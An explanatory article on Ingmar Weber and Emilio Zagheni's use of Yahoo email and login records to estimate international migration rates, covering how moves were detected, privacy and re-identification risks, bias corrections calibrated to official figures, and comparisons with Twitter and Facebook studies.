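# Ingmar Weber's study of international migration with Yahoo email data

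## The missing migration figures and the Yahoo records

Digital demography is the study of births, deaths and migration through the data people leave behind when they use digital services. Two early studies used records from Yahoo, then one of the world's largest email providers. In *You are where you e-mail* (2012), the computer scientist Ingmar Weber and the demographer Emilio Zagheni estimated international migration rates by age and sex from the places where 43 million Yahoo users had sent their email. A year later, they and the sociologist Bogdan State mapped moves between pairs of countries from the places where more than 100 million users had logged in to Yahoo's services. The first study covers emails sent from September 2009 to June 2011, and the second covers logins from July 2011 to July 2012. The studies also define a migrant differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

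Both studies addressed a gap in official statistics. Governments had fairly good figures on how many people from abroad lived in their countries, but rather poor figures on how many people moved.

### Stocks, flows and the people who leave

A migrant stock is the number of people living in a country on a given date who came from elsewhere. A migration flow is the number of people who move from one country to another during a period. The United Nations put the world's migrant stock at 281 million in 2020, while Chi, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring global migration flows using online data*, estimated from Facebook records that 39.1 million people migrated in 2022.

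A census can measure the stock of migrants by asking people where they were born, but it measures flows much less well. Suppose a country counts 100,000 foreign-born residents in one census and 100,000 again ten years later. Leaving deaths aside, perhaps nobody moved, or perhaps 60,000 left and 60,000 others replaced them. Anyone who arrived after the first count and left before the second appears in neither. *Inferring Migrations* (Hughes, Zagheni and colleagues, 2016), a report for the European Commission that Weber co-wrote, describes World Bank tables of migrant stocks for 226 countries. Coverage of flows was far poorer and stayed poor. A decade after the Yahoo studies, the International Organization for Migration could find only 45 governments that provided any flow data. David McKenzie, an economist who discussed the login study in the World Bank's *Measuring International Mobility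 Through Where People Log In to Commonly Used Websites*, remarked that statisticians measure the movement of people much less accurately than that of goods or money.

Even the governments that published flows counted different things. To count as a migrant, a person has to cross a border and stay for a minimum time, which was three months in some countries, six in others and twelve in others. A student who goes abroad for eight months is a migrant under the first two rules and a visitor under the third. When two countries apply different rules, they will publish different totals for the same flow between them. The United Nations recommends twelve months, and a European regulation of 2007 obliged member states to supply figures on a common definition. But each state converted its own data in its own way, and Hughes and colleagues still saw large discrepancies in the results. Some of the differences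 are unrelated to length of stay. Chi and colleagues point out that Slovakia reports only immigrants who receive a permanent residence permit.

Official migration records are weakest on departures. Many European countries keep a population register, a list of residents that the authorities update as people arrive, leave, are born and die. Newcomers have some reason to register, since it can give them access to public services. People who leave gain little by deregistering, and may prefer to stay on the register in case the move goes wrong. Lithuania is an exception because its residents must carry health insurance, which gives emigrants a reason to deregister. Registers also miss some arrivals. In the Netherlands, many people from Central and Eastern Europe never registered. Britain, which has no such register, relied on interviews with passengers at airports, ports and rail terminals, so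 it recorded travellers' intentions, which they did not always carry out.

The United States had the most conspicuous gap in its migration figures. It collected many statistics on immigrants but had no system for tracking emigrants, as Zagheni explained in *You are where you e-mail* (2012), the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's press release for the paper of the same name.

Statisticians had tried to fix the figures with models. One European project combined reports from sending and receiving countries with expert judgement to produce harmonised estimates of migration flows among 31 countries for 2002 to 2008. That approach needs official reports, which did not exist for much of the world.

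### The authors and the records

Weber worked at Yahoo Research in Barcelona when he and Zagheni did the email study, and later moved to the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha. He had already used Yahoo's data in *The Demographics of Web Search* (2010), written with Carlos Castillo, which linked search records to details that users had given about themselves. Zagheni, at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Rostock, contributed expertise in demography, including how to define a migration rate and which official figures were reliable enough to serve as a check. State came to Yahoo as an intern from Stanford University and is the first author of the login study.

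In iRevolutions' *Using E-Mail Data to Estimate International Migration Rates*, one of Weber's colleagues in Qatar quoted the researchers' description of the email records. For each message, they had the date and an estimate of where the user had sent it from. They could also link the message to its sender, and so to the date of birth and gender the sender had entered when opening the account. Any false birth date carried over into the analysis. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, the researchers did not have access to the recipients, subject or content of any message.

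Each email shows only which country an account was used in on one day, but nearly two years of emails give a history of where a person has been. Zagheni and Weber took the country from which a person sent most of their messages to be their country of residence. A dated history also eases the problem of definitions. A statistical office decides how long a stay must last to count as migration before it collects any data, but a researcher with these records can set the threshold afterwards, at six months or twelve, and apply the same rule to every country.

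The location came from IP geolocation, which here meant inferring a country from the internet address a device connects from. Regional registries assign these addresses in blocks to internet providers and other organisations, and record who holds each block. Specialised databases build on those records to match each address to a place. Most providers serve customers in one country, so the country is usually right. The city is less reliable, because a provider can move addresses from one town to another without notice, or route a whole region's traffic through a single gateway, which may make every customer in the region appear to be near the gateway.

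Login data sometimes place users in the wrong country. An employee who connects through her company's network may appear to be at its foreign headquarters, and a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another machine, can make a user appear to be on another continent. A change of network can therefore look like a move to another country. State, Weber and Zagheni cleaned the login data before counting moves.

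### Privacy

The data contained random user IDs instead of names, and the authors published only rates and counts for groups. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research claimed in its press release that because the data were anonymized, "identifying individuals was impossible".

To detect a move, the researchers had to know that the account writing from Mexico in March was the same one writing from the United States in October. An ID that stays fixed across messages makes this possible, but it also links a person's locations into a trail, which is often distinctive. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and co-authors showed that four known places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset of 1.5 million.

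Some researchers objected that such results come from small datasets, and that people would be harder to single out in a large one. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection on three months of phone records from one million people. They measured how the share of unique trails fell as the sample grew, and fitted a model to extrapolate to larger populations. The model estimated that four known points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. A lower bound that depends less on the model was 22%, which is far lower but still leaves re-identification possible. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), an analysis of movements in a Japanese city, one known point singled out about 13% of people, and two about 97%.

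The Yahoo migration studies located people only by country, whereas each point in the phone data was an area of about one square kilometre at a particular hour. Farzanehfar and colleagues note that coarser data reduce the risk of identification only slowly, but a country is vastly larger than a square kilometre, and someone who never goes abroad has the same country record as millions of neighbours. In the login study, 96.68% of users appeared in one country only, 3.10% in two, 0.20% in three and 0.03% in four or more. The users who appeared in more than one country are the ones at risk, since a dated route through four countries may well belong to one person alone. Migrants, whom both studies set out to find, are therefore among the people most exposed by country-level data.

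The email records also included each user's full date of birth and sex. According to a page of the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that the combination of these two facts and a five-digit ZIP code was likely to be unique for 87% of the US population. The figure was 53% with a town instead of a ZIP code, and 18% with a county. Golle repeated the ZIP code calculation on a later census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

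A country is much larger than a county, but a rough calculation suggests that birth date and sex could still single out many people in a country with few Yahoo users. Birth dates spread over sixty years, for two sexes, make about 44,000 combinations. If 43 million users were spread evenly across them, roughly a thousand people would share each one, so birth date and sex alone would identify nobody in the full dataset. In a country with 40,000 users, about four in ten would be the only user there with their birth date and sex. Real users are concentrated at certain ages, which would lower that figure somewhat. Knowing a second country in a user's location record would narrow the search further, as would knowing the dates of the messages, which anyone who has kept a friend's old emails can look up.

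Putting a name to a record that has been singled out requires outside information, and it used to take a skilled person hours. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) had AI agents attempt this with simulated location traces built around the real home and work addresses of 43 consenting people. The agents correctly named 18 of them. Location traces that reveal a home address are far easier to link to a name than a list of countries, so the result is weak evidence about the Yahoo data as the researchers analysed them. But it does suggest that the effort of naming people is a poor safeguard to rely on when deciding whether to release detailed records.

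Zagheni and Weber do not mention consent or ethical review in the abstract of their paper, and neither does the institute in its press release. McKenzie describes the users as anonymized in his summary of the login study but does not discuss the matter further. Four years after the email study, Zagheni and Weber were more cautious. In a report for the European Commission, they, Hughes and other colleagues wrote of mobile phone records that anonymization "does not necessarily address all the issues" of informed consent and privacy. The same holds for email, because a person who opens an account to write to relatives has not agreed to appear in a study of migration, even if the researchers hide the person's name.

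### Who could check the results

In practice, the records' strongest protection was probably that very few people could access them, which also kept other researchers from rerunning the analysis. Hughes and colleagues list Yahoo's data as unavailable for purchase and open only to those who collaborate with the company's researchers. They say internet companies withhold data both to protect personal information and because competitors could use a table of users by region to see how large a company's business is in each place.

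In a passage that iRevolutions reproduced, Zagheni and Weber called for new models of data sharing between companies and universities. These models would protect users' privacy and the companies' interests while still allowing the "reproducibility in scientific publishing" that other scientists expect.

The Facebook study of 2025 had five authors, four of whom worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. They publicly released monthly migration estimates for pairs of countries, but first added random noise using techniques from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a published figure can reveal about any one person. In the standard version, if two datasets are identical except that one includes a certain person, the probability of publishing any given result may differ between them by no more than a fixed factor, *e*^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. A table showing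 that exactly one person moved between two small countries in May might identify that person, but the added noise prevents readers from knowing whether the count is real.

The noise changed 95% of the monthly estimates by fewer than seven people. That is negligible for Mexico to the United States, where Chi and colleagues counted close to a million migrants in 2022, but for a pair of countries with five movers a month, the noise can be larger than the flow itself. Whenever the noise pushed an estimate below zero, they set it to zero, which raises the smallest flows on average. They give this as part of the reason their figures for small flows into New Zealand are higher than the government's.

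No institutional review board examined the Facebook study, though it passed Meta's internal privacy review. The individual records remain closed to outsiders, as Yahoo's did. Outsiders can download the flows and compare them with any official series, but they cannot repeat the step of inferring moves from users' locations.

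## From emails to migration rates by age and sex

Zagheni and Weber assigned each user a country of residence in an earlier and a later period, then counted the users whose country had changed. For each age and sex, they divided the number of movers by the number of users who could have moved.

### From emails to moves

Once each email has a country, the study treats the country that accounts for most of a user's emails in a period as that user's residence for the period.

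Between September 2009 and June 2010, a hypothetical 27-year-old woman sends 170 emails from the United States and 30 from Mexico, so she counts as a US resident. Over the next twelve months she sends 150 from Mexico and 90 from the United States, so she now counts as a resident of Mexico and as one migrant from the United States to Mexico. The 30 emails from her earlier visit to Mexico don't affect the migration count.

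The rule is less clear when someone's emails come from three countries. A user with 40% of his emails from Spain, 35% from France and 25% from Morocco lives in Spain if the largest share is enough, but has no country of residence if the rule requires more than half. In 2014, Zagheni, Garimella and colleagues applied a stricter rule to tweets tagged with the user's coordinates in *Inferring International and Internal Migration Patterns from Twitter Data*. They excluded a user's data for any four-month period unless the country with the most tweets had at least three times as many as the country with the second most. That test would exclude the man with three countries and the woman who moved to Mexico, since 150 is less than three times 90. Strict requirements also shrink the sample. Zagheni and colleagues started with about 500,000 Twitter users, and only about 15,000 had at least three usable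 tweets in every period.

The length of the periods also affects who counts as a migrant, and the published accounts of the email study differ on it. In its English press release, the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research compares September 2009 to June 2010 with July 2010 to June 2011. It counts as US emigrants the people who wrote mainly from the United States in the first period and "consistently" wrote mainly from abroad in the second. In the German version, *Globale Wanderungstrends im E-Mail-Verkehr entdeckt* (2012), the institute describes people who wrote mainly from the United States in the last months of 2010 and mainly from another country in the first months of 2011. It adds that noticeably fewer people had left over the same months a year earlier.

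The two captions may describe different calculations. The English periods take up the whole dataset, so they allow only one comparison per country, which gives a rate but no trend. To say that departures rose from one year to the next, the researchers needed at least two comparisons, which the shorter German periods would allow.

With the English periods, and a user who writes at a steady pace, a permanent move registers only if it falls between about February and December 2010, so the result is close to an annual rate. Someone who left in November 2009 had already sent most of her first-period emails from the new country, and someone who left in March 2011 still sent most of her second-period emails from the old one. A temporary stay has to fill more than half of the second period, or about six months. Seven months abroad from July 2010 to January 2011 would therefore count as a move, but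 seven months from April to October 2010 would not, because the stay is split between the two periods. If "consistently" means month after month, the test is stricter. With periods of four months, a stay of little more than two months could be enough.

### Dividing by the people who could have moved

For each age group and sex, the migration rate is

*m* = *M* / *N*

where *N* is the number of users who lived in the country in the first period and *M* is the number of those who lived elsewhere in the second. The figures below are invented.

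| Group | Residents in the first period (*N*) | Abroad in the second (*M*) | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 25–29 | 50,000 | 400 | 8 |
| Men aged 25–29 | 45,000 | 450 | 10 |
| Women aged 50–54 | 20,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Men aged 50–54 | 25,000 | 50 | 2 |

The calculation includes only users who sent email in both periods, because there is no way to tell whether someone who stopped using their account has moved. The rates will therefore be too low if people tend to switch email providers when they emigrate. Zagheni and Weber also multiplied their estimates by a correction factor because Yahoo users differed from the general population.

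A single rate for all ages can mislead because it depends partly on the population's age structure. The women in the table have a combined rate of 6.3 per 1,000. If the country had 20,000 younger women and 50,000 older ones instead, the combined rate would be 3.7, even though women of each age would be just as likely to leave. *Bringing Age Back In* (2024) addresses this problem in migration forecasts by estimating rates adjusted for each country's age structure, for five-year periods from 1950 to 2020. Zagheni and Weber could calculate the rates for each age directly because the accounts included dates of birth.

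### The usual age profile

Migration rates follow a similar pattern by age in most places. Andrei Rogers and Luis Castro gave the standard description in *Model Migration Schedules* (1981). Infants move fairly often because their parents are young. The rate falls through childhood, climbs steeply around the age of 20, peaks a few years later and then declines slowly. Some populations have another, smaller rise around retirement. Without that rise, the rate at age *x* is

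*m*(*x*) = *a*₁ exp(−*α*₁*x*) + *a*₂ exp{−*α*₂(*x* − *μ*₂) − exp[−*λ*₂(*x* − *μ*₂)]} + *c*

The first term describes the decline in migration through childhood, which starts at *a*₁ and falls at a speed set by *α*₁. The second describes the peak in young adulthood. Its height depends mainly on *a*₂ and its position on *μ*₂, while *λ*₂ sets how steeply the rate rises and *α*₂ how quickly it falls. The constant *c* is a low level of migration that is the same at every age.

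The hump peaks at age *μ*₂ + ln(*λ*₂/*α*₂)/*λ*₂. For example, the peak is at about 23.5 years if *μ*₂ = 20, *λ*₂ = 0.4 and *α*₂ = 0.1. If we also set *a*₁ = 0.02, *α*₁ = 0.1, *a*₂ = 0.06 and *c* = 0.003, the formula gives a rate of about 38 per 1,000 at the peak and 6 per 1,000 at age 50.

Email data contain little information about the childhood part of the curve, since few small children write emails. For adults, the schedule provides a rough check on the method. If the method works, the rates should climb around age 20 and decline from about the late twenties.

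### Departures from the United States and a rise in mobility

The email data produced the first curve of US emigration by age and sex. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, US emigration rose markedly after the financial crisis. Mobility rose similarly in nearly all developed countries, with exceptions such as Switzerland and Taiwan.

The link to the crisis is tentative. The records begin in September 2009, a year after the worst of the panic, so they cannot show whether mobility was returning to its pre-crisis level. The series also covers only two years, and a change in habits could produce the same result. If people wrote more emails while travelling in 2011 than in 2010, as smartphones spread, more long trips would be counted as moves. The rise may also have been brief. In the Twitter data, Zagheni and colleagues found that departures from the United States fell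 slightly between 2011 and 2012 relative to the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This evidence is also weak, because few Twitter users remained in the sample.

Mobility rose faster for women than for men. According to the German release, this is a relative increase. If the rate for men goes from 10 to 11 per 1,000 and the rate for women from 5 to 6, women's mobility has grown by 20% and men's by 10%, but men still move more. In the abstract published by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, Zagheni and Weber are more confident in this comparison of trends than in the rates at any one date, which are uncertain because of selection bias, especially in developing countries. They found no such common pattern by age, and write in a passage quoted by iRevolutions that the rate of increase for different age groups "varies across countries".

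### Moving between Mexico and the United States

The researchers also found that most people who moved from Mexico to the United States had either spent time in the US beforehand or went back to visit Mexico soon afterwards, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. A census that asks where people lived a year earlier would record a single move and miss these visits.

People in their thirties were the most mobile across the border, and those aged 50 and over were the least. This peak is later than in the usual age schedule of migration, possibly because cross-border mobility includes visits as well as changes of residence, and people with jobs or relatives in both countries may go back and forth for many years.

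Another possible explanation is that Yahoo users were an unusual group of Mexican migrants. Migrants who entered the United States without papers cannot easily visit home and return. In *Migrant by Proxy* (2026), Bircan, Sîrbu and colleagues warned that undocumented migrants without a stable internet connection may disappear entirely from studies that infer migration from digital traces. The frequent visits may therefore be typical of migrants who had both legal status and an email account, but much less typical of other migrants.

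### "Qualitatively consistent" with official figures

Zagheni and Weber describe their age profiles as "qualitatively consistent" with official data, meaning that the email rates rise, peak and fall at roughly the same ages as official rates, though their values may differ. For example, if official rates were 2, 8 and 4 per 1,000 at ages 18, 25 and 40, email rates of 4, 16 and 8 would produce a profile with the same shape, despite being twice as high.

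Agreement in shape still suggests that the method detects real movement. If most of the apparent moves came from faulty locations, they would probably affect users of all ages about equally, and the profile would be nearly flat rather than peaking in young adulthood. The peak is weaker evidence that the movement is migration, since exchange students and backpackers are young too.

The researchers could also make this check only where good official figures existed, mostly in Europe, and they used European figures to set their correction factors as well. They had no comparable figures for checking the US emigration curve. Emigration is hard to check elsewhere too. Chi and colleagues tested their Facebook estimates against official series, including monthly figures from New Zealand and the Swedish population register, but only for immigration, because official records of departures are weaker.

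### Wrong places

The study treats users as living in the country most of their emails came from, so an error in locating a single email has little effect. If the geolocation database misplaces one email in fifty at random, a user who writes 100 emails from Germany will still count as living in Germany.

Persistent errors are a bigger problem. If an employer routes its staff's internet traffic through a proxy server abroad, most of a user's emails can appear to come from the wrong country. Because migration is rare, a few such cases can distort a rate a lot. If 5 users in 1,000 really move and another 2 only seem to, the measured rate is 40% too high. At an age when just 1 in 1,000 moves, the same error triples the measured rate. The error therefore also makes the age profile flatter than it should be.

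*Sensing the Chinese Diaspora* (2018) criticises the Yahoo login study because internet addresses sometimes give the wrong location and often identify only a large region or a whole country. The Yahoo study needs only the country, so this coarseness matters little. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares geolocation databases with the listed locations of "looking glasses", servers that network operators let outsiders use to inspect internet routes. The databases agreed with the listings most often at the country level. However, the comparison tested servers rather than people's phones or laptops, and some of the listed locations were themselves doubtful.

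*Lost in the Prefix* (2026) is more relevant to ordinary users. It tests four databases against 37,302 known locations in 175 countries, including measurements of schools' internet connections collected by UNICEF. Accuracy varied by network type and region. The databases assign locations to whole blocks of addresses, and these blocks covered much larger areas on mobile networks and in the Global South. About 70% of the mobile blocks spanned more than 100 kilometres. The test gives no error rate for the Yahoo study, because a block of that size can still lie within one country and the databases tested are today's. But it suggests that locations are least reliable in developing countries, where Zagheni saw the greatest potential for this research.

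### Accounts, ages and long trips

Some people may have had several of the 43 million accounts, and others may have shared one. If someone stops using an old account when they emigrate and opens a new one abroad, neither account shows the move. Someone who keeps using two accounts after moving counts as two migrants. If a couple share an account while one of them works abroad, they may seem to move whenever the partner at home writes less. Bircan and colleagues describe a similar problem with phone data, where a woman's movements are recorded as her husband's if her SIM card is registered in his name. Likewise, the moves of everyone sharing an email account would be counted under the age and sex of the person who opened it.

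False birth dates flatten the age profile. If the true rate were 12 per 1,000 for people in their late twenties and 2 per 1,000 for people in their fifties, and a tenth of the accounts in each group belonged to the other, the measured rates would be 11 and 3. The younger group's rate would fall by only 8%, while the older group's would rise by half. Still, a stated birth date is probably better than what many other sources offer. Zagheni and colleagues had to estimate their Twitter users' ages by running face recognition software on profile pictures, which may have been taken when the users were younger.

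Long trips are harder to separate from moves, because the difference depends partly on what the traveller intends. *The Residence History Inference Problem* (2020) quotes a definition under which a person can become a resident on the day of arrival if she intends to stay for a considerable time. Someone who arrives with a one-way ticket may therefore be a migrant after a week, while a consultant on a long assignment may still be a visitor after five months, even though their emails could come from the same places on the same dates.

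The email rule also counts messages, which people don't send at a steady rate. Imagine someone who spends eight months at home, writing one email a day, and then two months travelling in Thailand, writing five a day. She sends about 240 emails from home and 300 from Thailand, so the rule makes her a resident of Thailand for all ten months. If she writes from home as usual in the next period, she will count as a migrant from Thailand to her own country.

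Other digital traces have different weaknesses. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (2026) studies return migration through the locations that people list in their profiles on GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites for programmers. Few people would edit their profile because of a holiday, but some forget to update it after they move. Combining several signals can reduce the error from any one of them. Chi and colleagues, for example, inferred where Facebook users lived from their internet addresses, stated home countries and activity on the site.

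## Correcting for people who are missing from the data

A sample of 43 million users can still give the wrong migration rate. A large sample reduces random error but not selection bias, which arises when the people in the data differ from the population the researchers want to describe.

In a country where few people are online, internet users tend to be richer and better educated than everyone else, and they probably move more often. Suppose that 20% of adults are online and that 15 in every 1,000 of them emigrate each year, compared with 5 in 1,000 of the rest. The true rate is 7 per 1,000 (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5), but the rate in the email data is 15. Adding another million email users of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

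More generally, let *p* be internet penetration, the share of a group that uses the internet. If people who are online move at the rate *m*₁ and people who are offline at the rate *m*₀, the email rate is too high by

(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

The error disappears if everyone is online, or if people move equally often whether they are online or not. Email data provide an estimate of *m*₁, and surveys of internet use provide *p*. Email data can't provide *m*₀, because people who are offline send no emails, so any correction has to make an assumption about how often they move.

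Hughes and colleagues explain that a well-designed survey, unlike the email data, should have little bias, but migration is so rare that even a fairly large sample contains few migrants. At a rate of 7 migrants per 1,000 people, a survey of 5,000 would find about 35, too few to divide by age and sex.

### A factor fitted to European figures

According to Hughes and colleagues, the correction factor that Zagheni and Weber applied to each age group and sex depended on internet penetration in that group and on a single parameter. If everyone in a group is online, no correction is needed and the factor is 1. At lower penetration the factor is below 1, which reduces the estimate.

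The correction factor lowers the migration rate because it only has to allow for offline people moving less often. A count of migrants would have to be scaled up to include them, but a migration rate divides movers by residents, and offline people are missing from both numbers.

The parameter sets how quickly the factor falls as penetration falls. Zagheni and Weber calibrated it against official migration rates for about a dozen countries, which the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research describes as European countries with fairly reliable data. Calibration means estimating a correction where trusted official figures exist and then applying it elsewhere. One way to set such a parameter is to try different values and keep the one that brings the corrected rates closest to the official ones.

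The following example uses invented figures and two invented formulas, both different from the paper's. The factor is the square root of penetration in the first formula and falls linearly as penetration falls in the second. Rates are per 1,000.

| Group | Share online | Email rate | Official rate | Square-root correction | Straight-line correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, men aged 25–29 | 81% | 10 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
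| Country A, men aged 60–64 | 49% | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Country B, men aged 25–29 | 25% | 12 | none | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Country B, men aged 60–64 | 4% | 5 | none | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Both formulas give estimates close to Country A's official figures. Country B has no official figures, so its estimates depend entirely on the formula. For men in their late twenties, the correction roughly halves the email rate.

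A graph of immigration to the Philippines, reproduced by iRevolutions, shows how much the study's correction changed the estimates. It plots the estimated rates by age and sex with a grey band, and the uncorrected estimates would lie at the band's upper edge. The band shows the size of the correction, not a margin of error. Where it is wide, the estimate relies heavily on the assumption about people offline, but the band doesn't show whether that assumption is right.

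The correction may also have missed differences among people who were online. According to iRevolutions, the researchers used international statistics on internet use by age and sex, rather than statistics on Yahoo use. In a country where most people used another email provider, Yahoo's customers could have been more mobile than other internet users. The login study included no comparable correction.

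### Where the correction is least certain

The European countries used for calibration had many people online, so they needed only a modest correction. The correction is much larger in countries where few people are online, and these countries often lack official figures to check it against.

The two formulas in the table make different assumptions about people who are offline. The straight-line version assumes that they always emigrate at a little under half the rate of people who are online. The square-root version assumes that their emigration rate falls relative to that of people online as internet penetration falls. The difference between the two estimates is negligible in Country A, but for older men in Country B, one estimate is two and a half times the other. More data from Country A would not settle which estimate is better.

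Zagheni and Weber acknowledged this uncertainty in 2012, and in *Demographic research with non-representative internet data* (2015) they turned the correction into a more general method. They treat the true value for a group as depending on the observed value and a bias, which depends on penetration and perhaps on other characteristics of the group. Researchers estimate that relationship where they have official figures, then use it to predict the bias where they have none. The 2012 correction factor is a case of this method with penetration as the only characteristic.

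The method works only if the bias follows a regular pattern across places, groups and time. Zagheni and Weber concede that it may not. If the bias varies unpredictably and there are no official figures to keep recalibrating the model, they consider the problem beyond the scope of their paper.

Errors in the official figures can also distort the calibration. Suppose the true rate for young men in Country A is 12 per 1,000, but the register shows only 9 because it omits a quarter of those who leave. The email rate of 10 is already too low, and calibration would lower it further. It would also lower the estimates for Country B, where nobody could detect the mistake. This is a realistic concern because many people leave European countries without deregistering.

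Rampazzo, Rango and Weber (2023), in *New Migration Data*, describe two Bayesian models that combine official and digital data. Such models start with assumptions about the errors in each source and revise them as data come in. One model uses a large American survey as the standard and adjusts the digital data towards it. The other treats both sources as biased, which is closer to the situation in Europe. Both still need official or survey data, and the researchers conclude that digital traces should supplement those data rather than replace them. Zagheni was less cautious in the institute's 2012 press release, where he described official records as outdated and inconsistent and claimed that internet data did "not have these drawbacks".

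### Comparing changes instead of levels

Without official figures, researchers may still be able to measure changes in migration using difference in differences. This method compares the change in one group with the change in another, so that errors common to both cancel out.

Zagheni and colleagues used this approach in their Twitter study of 2014. Their sample was young and about 63% male, judging by profile pictures, so they did not treat its migration rates as rates for the whole population. Instead they compared each country's rate with the average for the OECD countries in the study:

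*δ* = (*m*ₜ − *r*ₜ) − (*m*ₜ₋₁ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

Here *m* is the country's rate of departure, *r* is the average, and *t* and *t* − 1 are the later and earlier periods. Suppose the country's rate rises from 20 to 26 per 1,000 while the average rises from 15 to 19. Then *δ* = (26 − 19) − (20 − 15) = 2. If Twitter's users had become younger everywhere, and this had added 4 per 1,000 to every country's rate, the 4 would cancel out, leaving a relative rise of 2.

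The result is only relative, so a positive *δ* could mean that departures from the country rose, or that they fell by less than the average.

Subtraction removes an error that adds the same amount to every rate, but the 2012 correction assumes that bias multiplies rates. If true rates stay at 10 per 1,000 in one country and 5 on average, but Twitter users go from moving twice as often as other people to moving three times as often, the observed rates rise from 20 to 30 and from 10 to 15. This makes *δ* 5, even though the true rates have not changed. Comparing percentage growth would avoid this error, since both observed rates rose by 50%.

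Zagheni and colleagues compared the last eight months of 2011 with the same months of 2012, which kept seasonal travel from distorting the trend. Relative to the average, departures rose from Spain, Greece and Ireland, which the economic crisis had hit hard, and fell from Italy, Portugal and Mexico. The Pew Research Center had already found that migration from Mexico to the United States declined from 2005 to 2010, and the tweets suggested that the decline was continuing.

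These results are plausible but weak. The study included countries with as few as 100 usable Twitter users in a period, and in a group of that size one person's move changes the rate by 10 per 1,000. Zagheni and colleagues warned that some of the short-term changes could be due to chance, and they had no official figures recent enough to check these changes against. They saw the method as a "barometer" that could give an early sign of a trend.

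The bias can also change abruptly. Rampazzo and colleagues cite a break in Facebook's advertising data in March 2019, when the estimated number of migrants on the platform dropped worldwide. Difference in differences would remove such a break only if it affected every country similarly.

The email study's comparison of women and men relies on similar reasoning. Suppose women's true rate rises from 4 to 5 per 1,000 and men's from 8 to 8.8, but the email data double the women's rates and multiply the men's by 1.5. The observed rates then rise from 8 to 10 for women and from 12 to 13.2 for men. All four observed rates are too high, but they still give the correct growth of 25% for women and 10% for men. The growth rates are correct even if the bias differs between the sexes, as long as each sex's bias stays constant over time. If both biases grow in the same proportion, the growth rates will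 be too high, but the data will still correctly show women's mobility growing faster than men's.

The comparison fails if the bias changes differently for each sex. Suppose women's true rate stays at 4, but the email data overstate it by a factor of 2 in the first year and 2.5 in the second. Women's mobility then seems to rise by 25% when it hasn't changed. This could happen if women started to email more often while travelling and men's habits stayed the same. A change in who is online could have the opposite effect. Under the assumption behind the 2012 correction, female users become more like other women as more women go online, so their bias shrinks. If women's internet use was catching up with men's, the raw data would understate the growth in women's mobility. The finding that women's mobility grew faster than men's is therefore more reliable than the rates, but it still depends on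 how the bias changed over those two years.

### A similar correction for Facebook users

Facebook data offer a much larger test of whether official figures from a few countries can correct estimates for other countries. Chi and colleagues used records from three billion users and, like Zagheni and Weber, assumed that internet users in poor countries are unusually mobile. Their article cites Zagheni and Weber's later work on Twitter and Facebook but neither of the Yahoo studies, so the similarity isn't evidence that they built on the email correction.

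Chi and colleagues wanted the number of migrants rather than a rate, so they had to scale up their counts of Facebook users. A simple method is to divide the count by the share of the population that uses Facebook. If 1,000 users leave a country where 10% of people have an account, this gives 10,000 migrants. But if emigrants are much more likely than others to use Facebook, the true number is far smaller. For poorer countries of origin, this method overstated migration to Sweden several times over.

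Their preferred method multiplies each country's count by

*W* = 1 / [*I* × *p* + (1 − *I*) × *r*]

where *p* is the share of people who use Facebook, *I* is national income per person as a fraction of the richest country's, and *r* is an offset that applies worldwide. In the richest country *I* is 1, so the formula reduces to simple weighting. In a very poor country, the weight depends almost entirely on *r*. With *p* = 0.1, *I* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.46, the value for 2019, the weight is about 2.3, and the 1,000 users represent about 2,300 migrants instead of 10,000. Where few people use Facebook, the correction therefore lowers the simple estimate, much as the 2012 factor lowered the email rates.

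Chi and colleagues set *r* separately for each year. They tried a range of values and kept the one that brought their estimates closest to New Zealand's official figures for arrivals from each country. New Zealand has unusually good statistics, but it is small and remote, and this one comparison determines much of the weight for every poor country.

The estimates nevertheless agree well with official data. For 2019, their correlation with New Zealand's figures is 0.98, where 1 would mean the two sets rise and fall exactly in proportion. This is partly circular, since the same figures were used to set the offset. The correlation of 0.94 with figures from 22 European countries is better evidence, because those figures were not used to choose *r*.

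Even so, a high correlation is a poor test of whether the weighting works, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the official figure. For migration to Sweden, the correlation was already between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the year, before Chi and colleagues applied any weights.

The income-based weights reduced the gap to Sweden's official figures by 53.3% compared with simple weighting. That improvement is substantial, but the baseline was poor, because simple weighting had made the estimates worse than the raw counts. In three of the four years, the income-based weights also had the smallest total error of all the methods tested.

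One alternative was to weight users so that their mix of ages, sexes and regions matched the population's. Pollsters often do this, and Hughes and colleagues cite a project that forecast elections from an adjusted survey of Xbox players. Weighting the Facebook data increased the error, especially for poor countries of origin, probably because a 25-year-old woman with a Facebook account is still more likely to emigrate than a woman of the same age and region without one. Zagheni and Weber also knew their users' age and sex, but adjusting for those alone would probably not have corrected their rates. They needed the official figures to estimate how much more mobile their users were than the population.

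The income-based method fails where migrants are less privileged than it assumes. Chi and colleagues underestimate migration from Samoa to New Zealand. Each year, New Zealand admits around 0.5% of Samoa's population, along with their dependents, through a lottery. Winning doesn't depend on wealth or education, so these migrants are less likely to be on Facebook than those who qualify for an ordinary visa, which makes the weight too low. Chi and colleagues also underestimate how many Syrians moved to Sweden in 2019, when most could expect a residence permit. Sweden tightened its policy the following year, and the underestimate shrank.

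The 2012 factor would have the same weakness. It can only lower a rate, so it would make the estimate worse wherever the people missing from the data move more than those in it, as refugees without internet access might.

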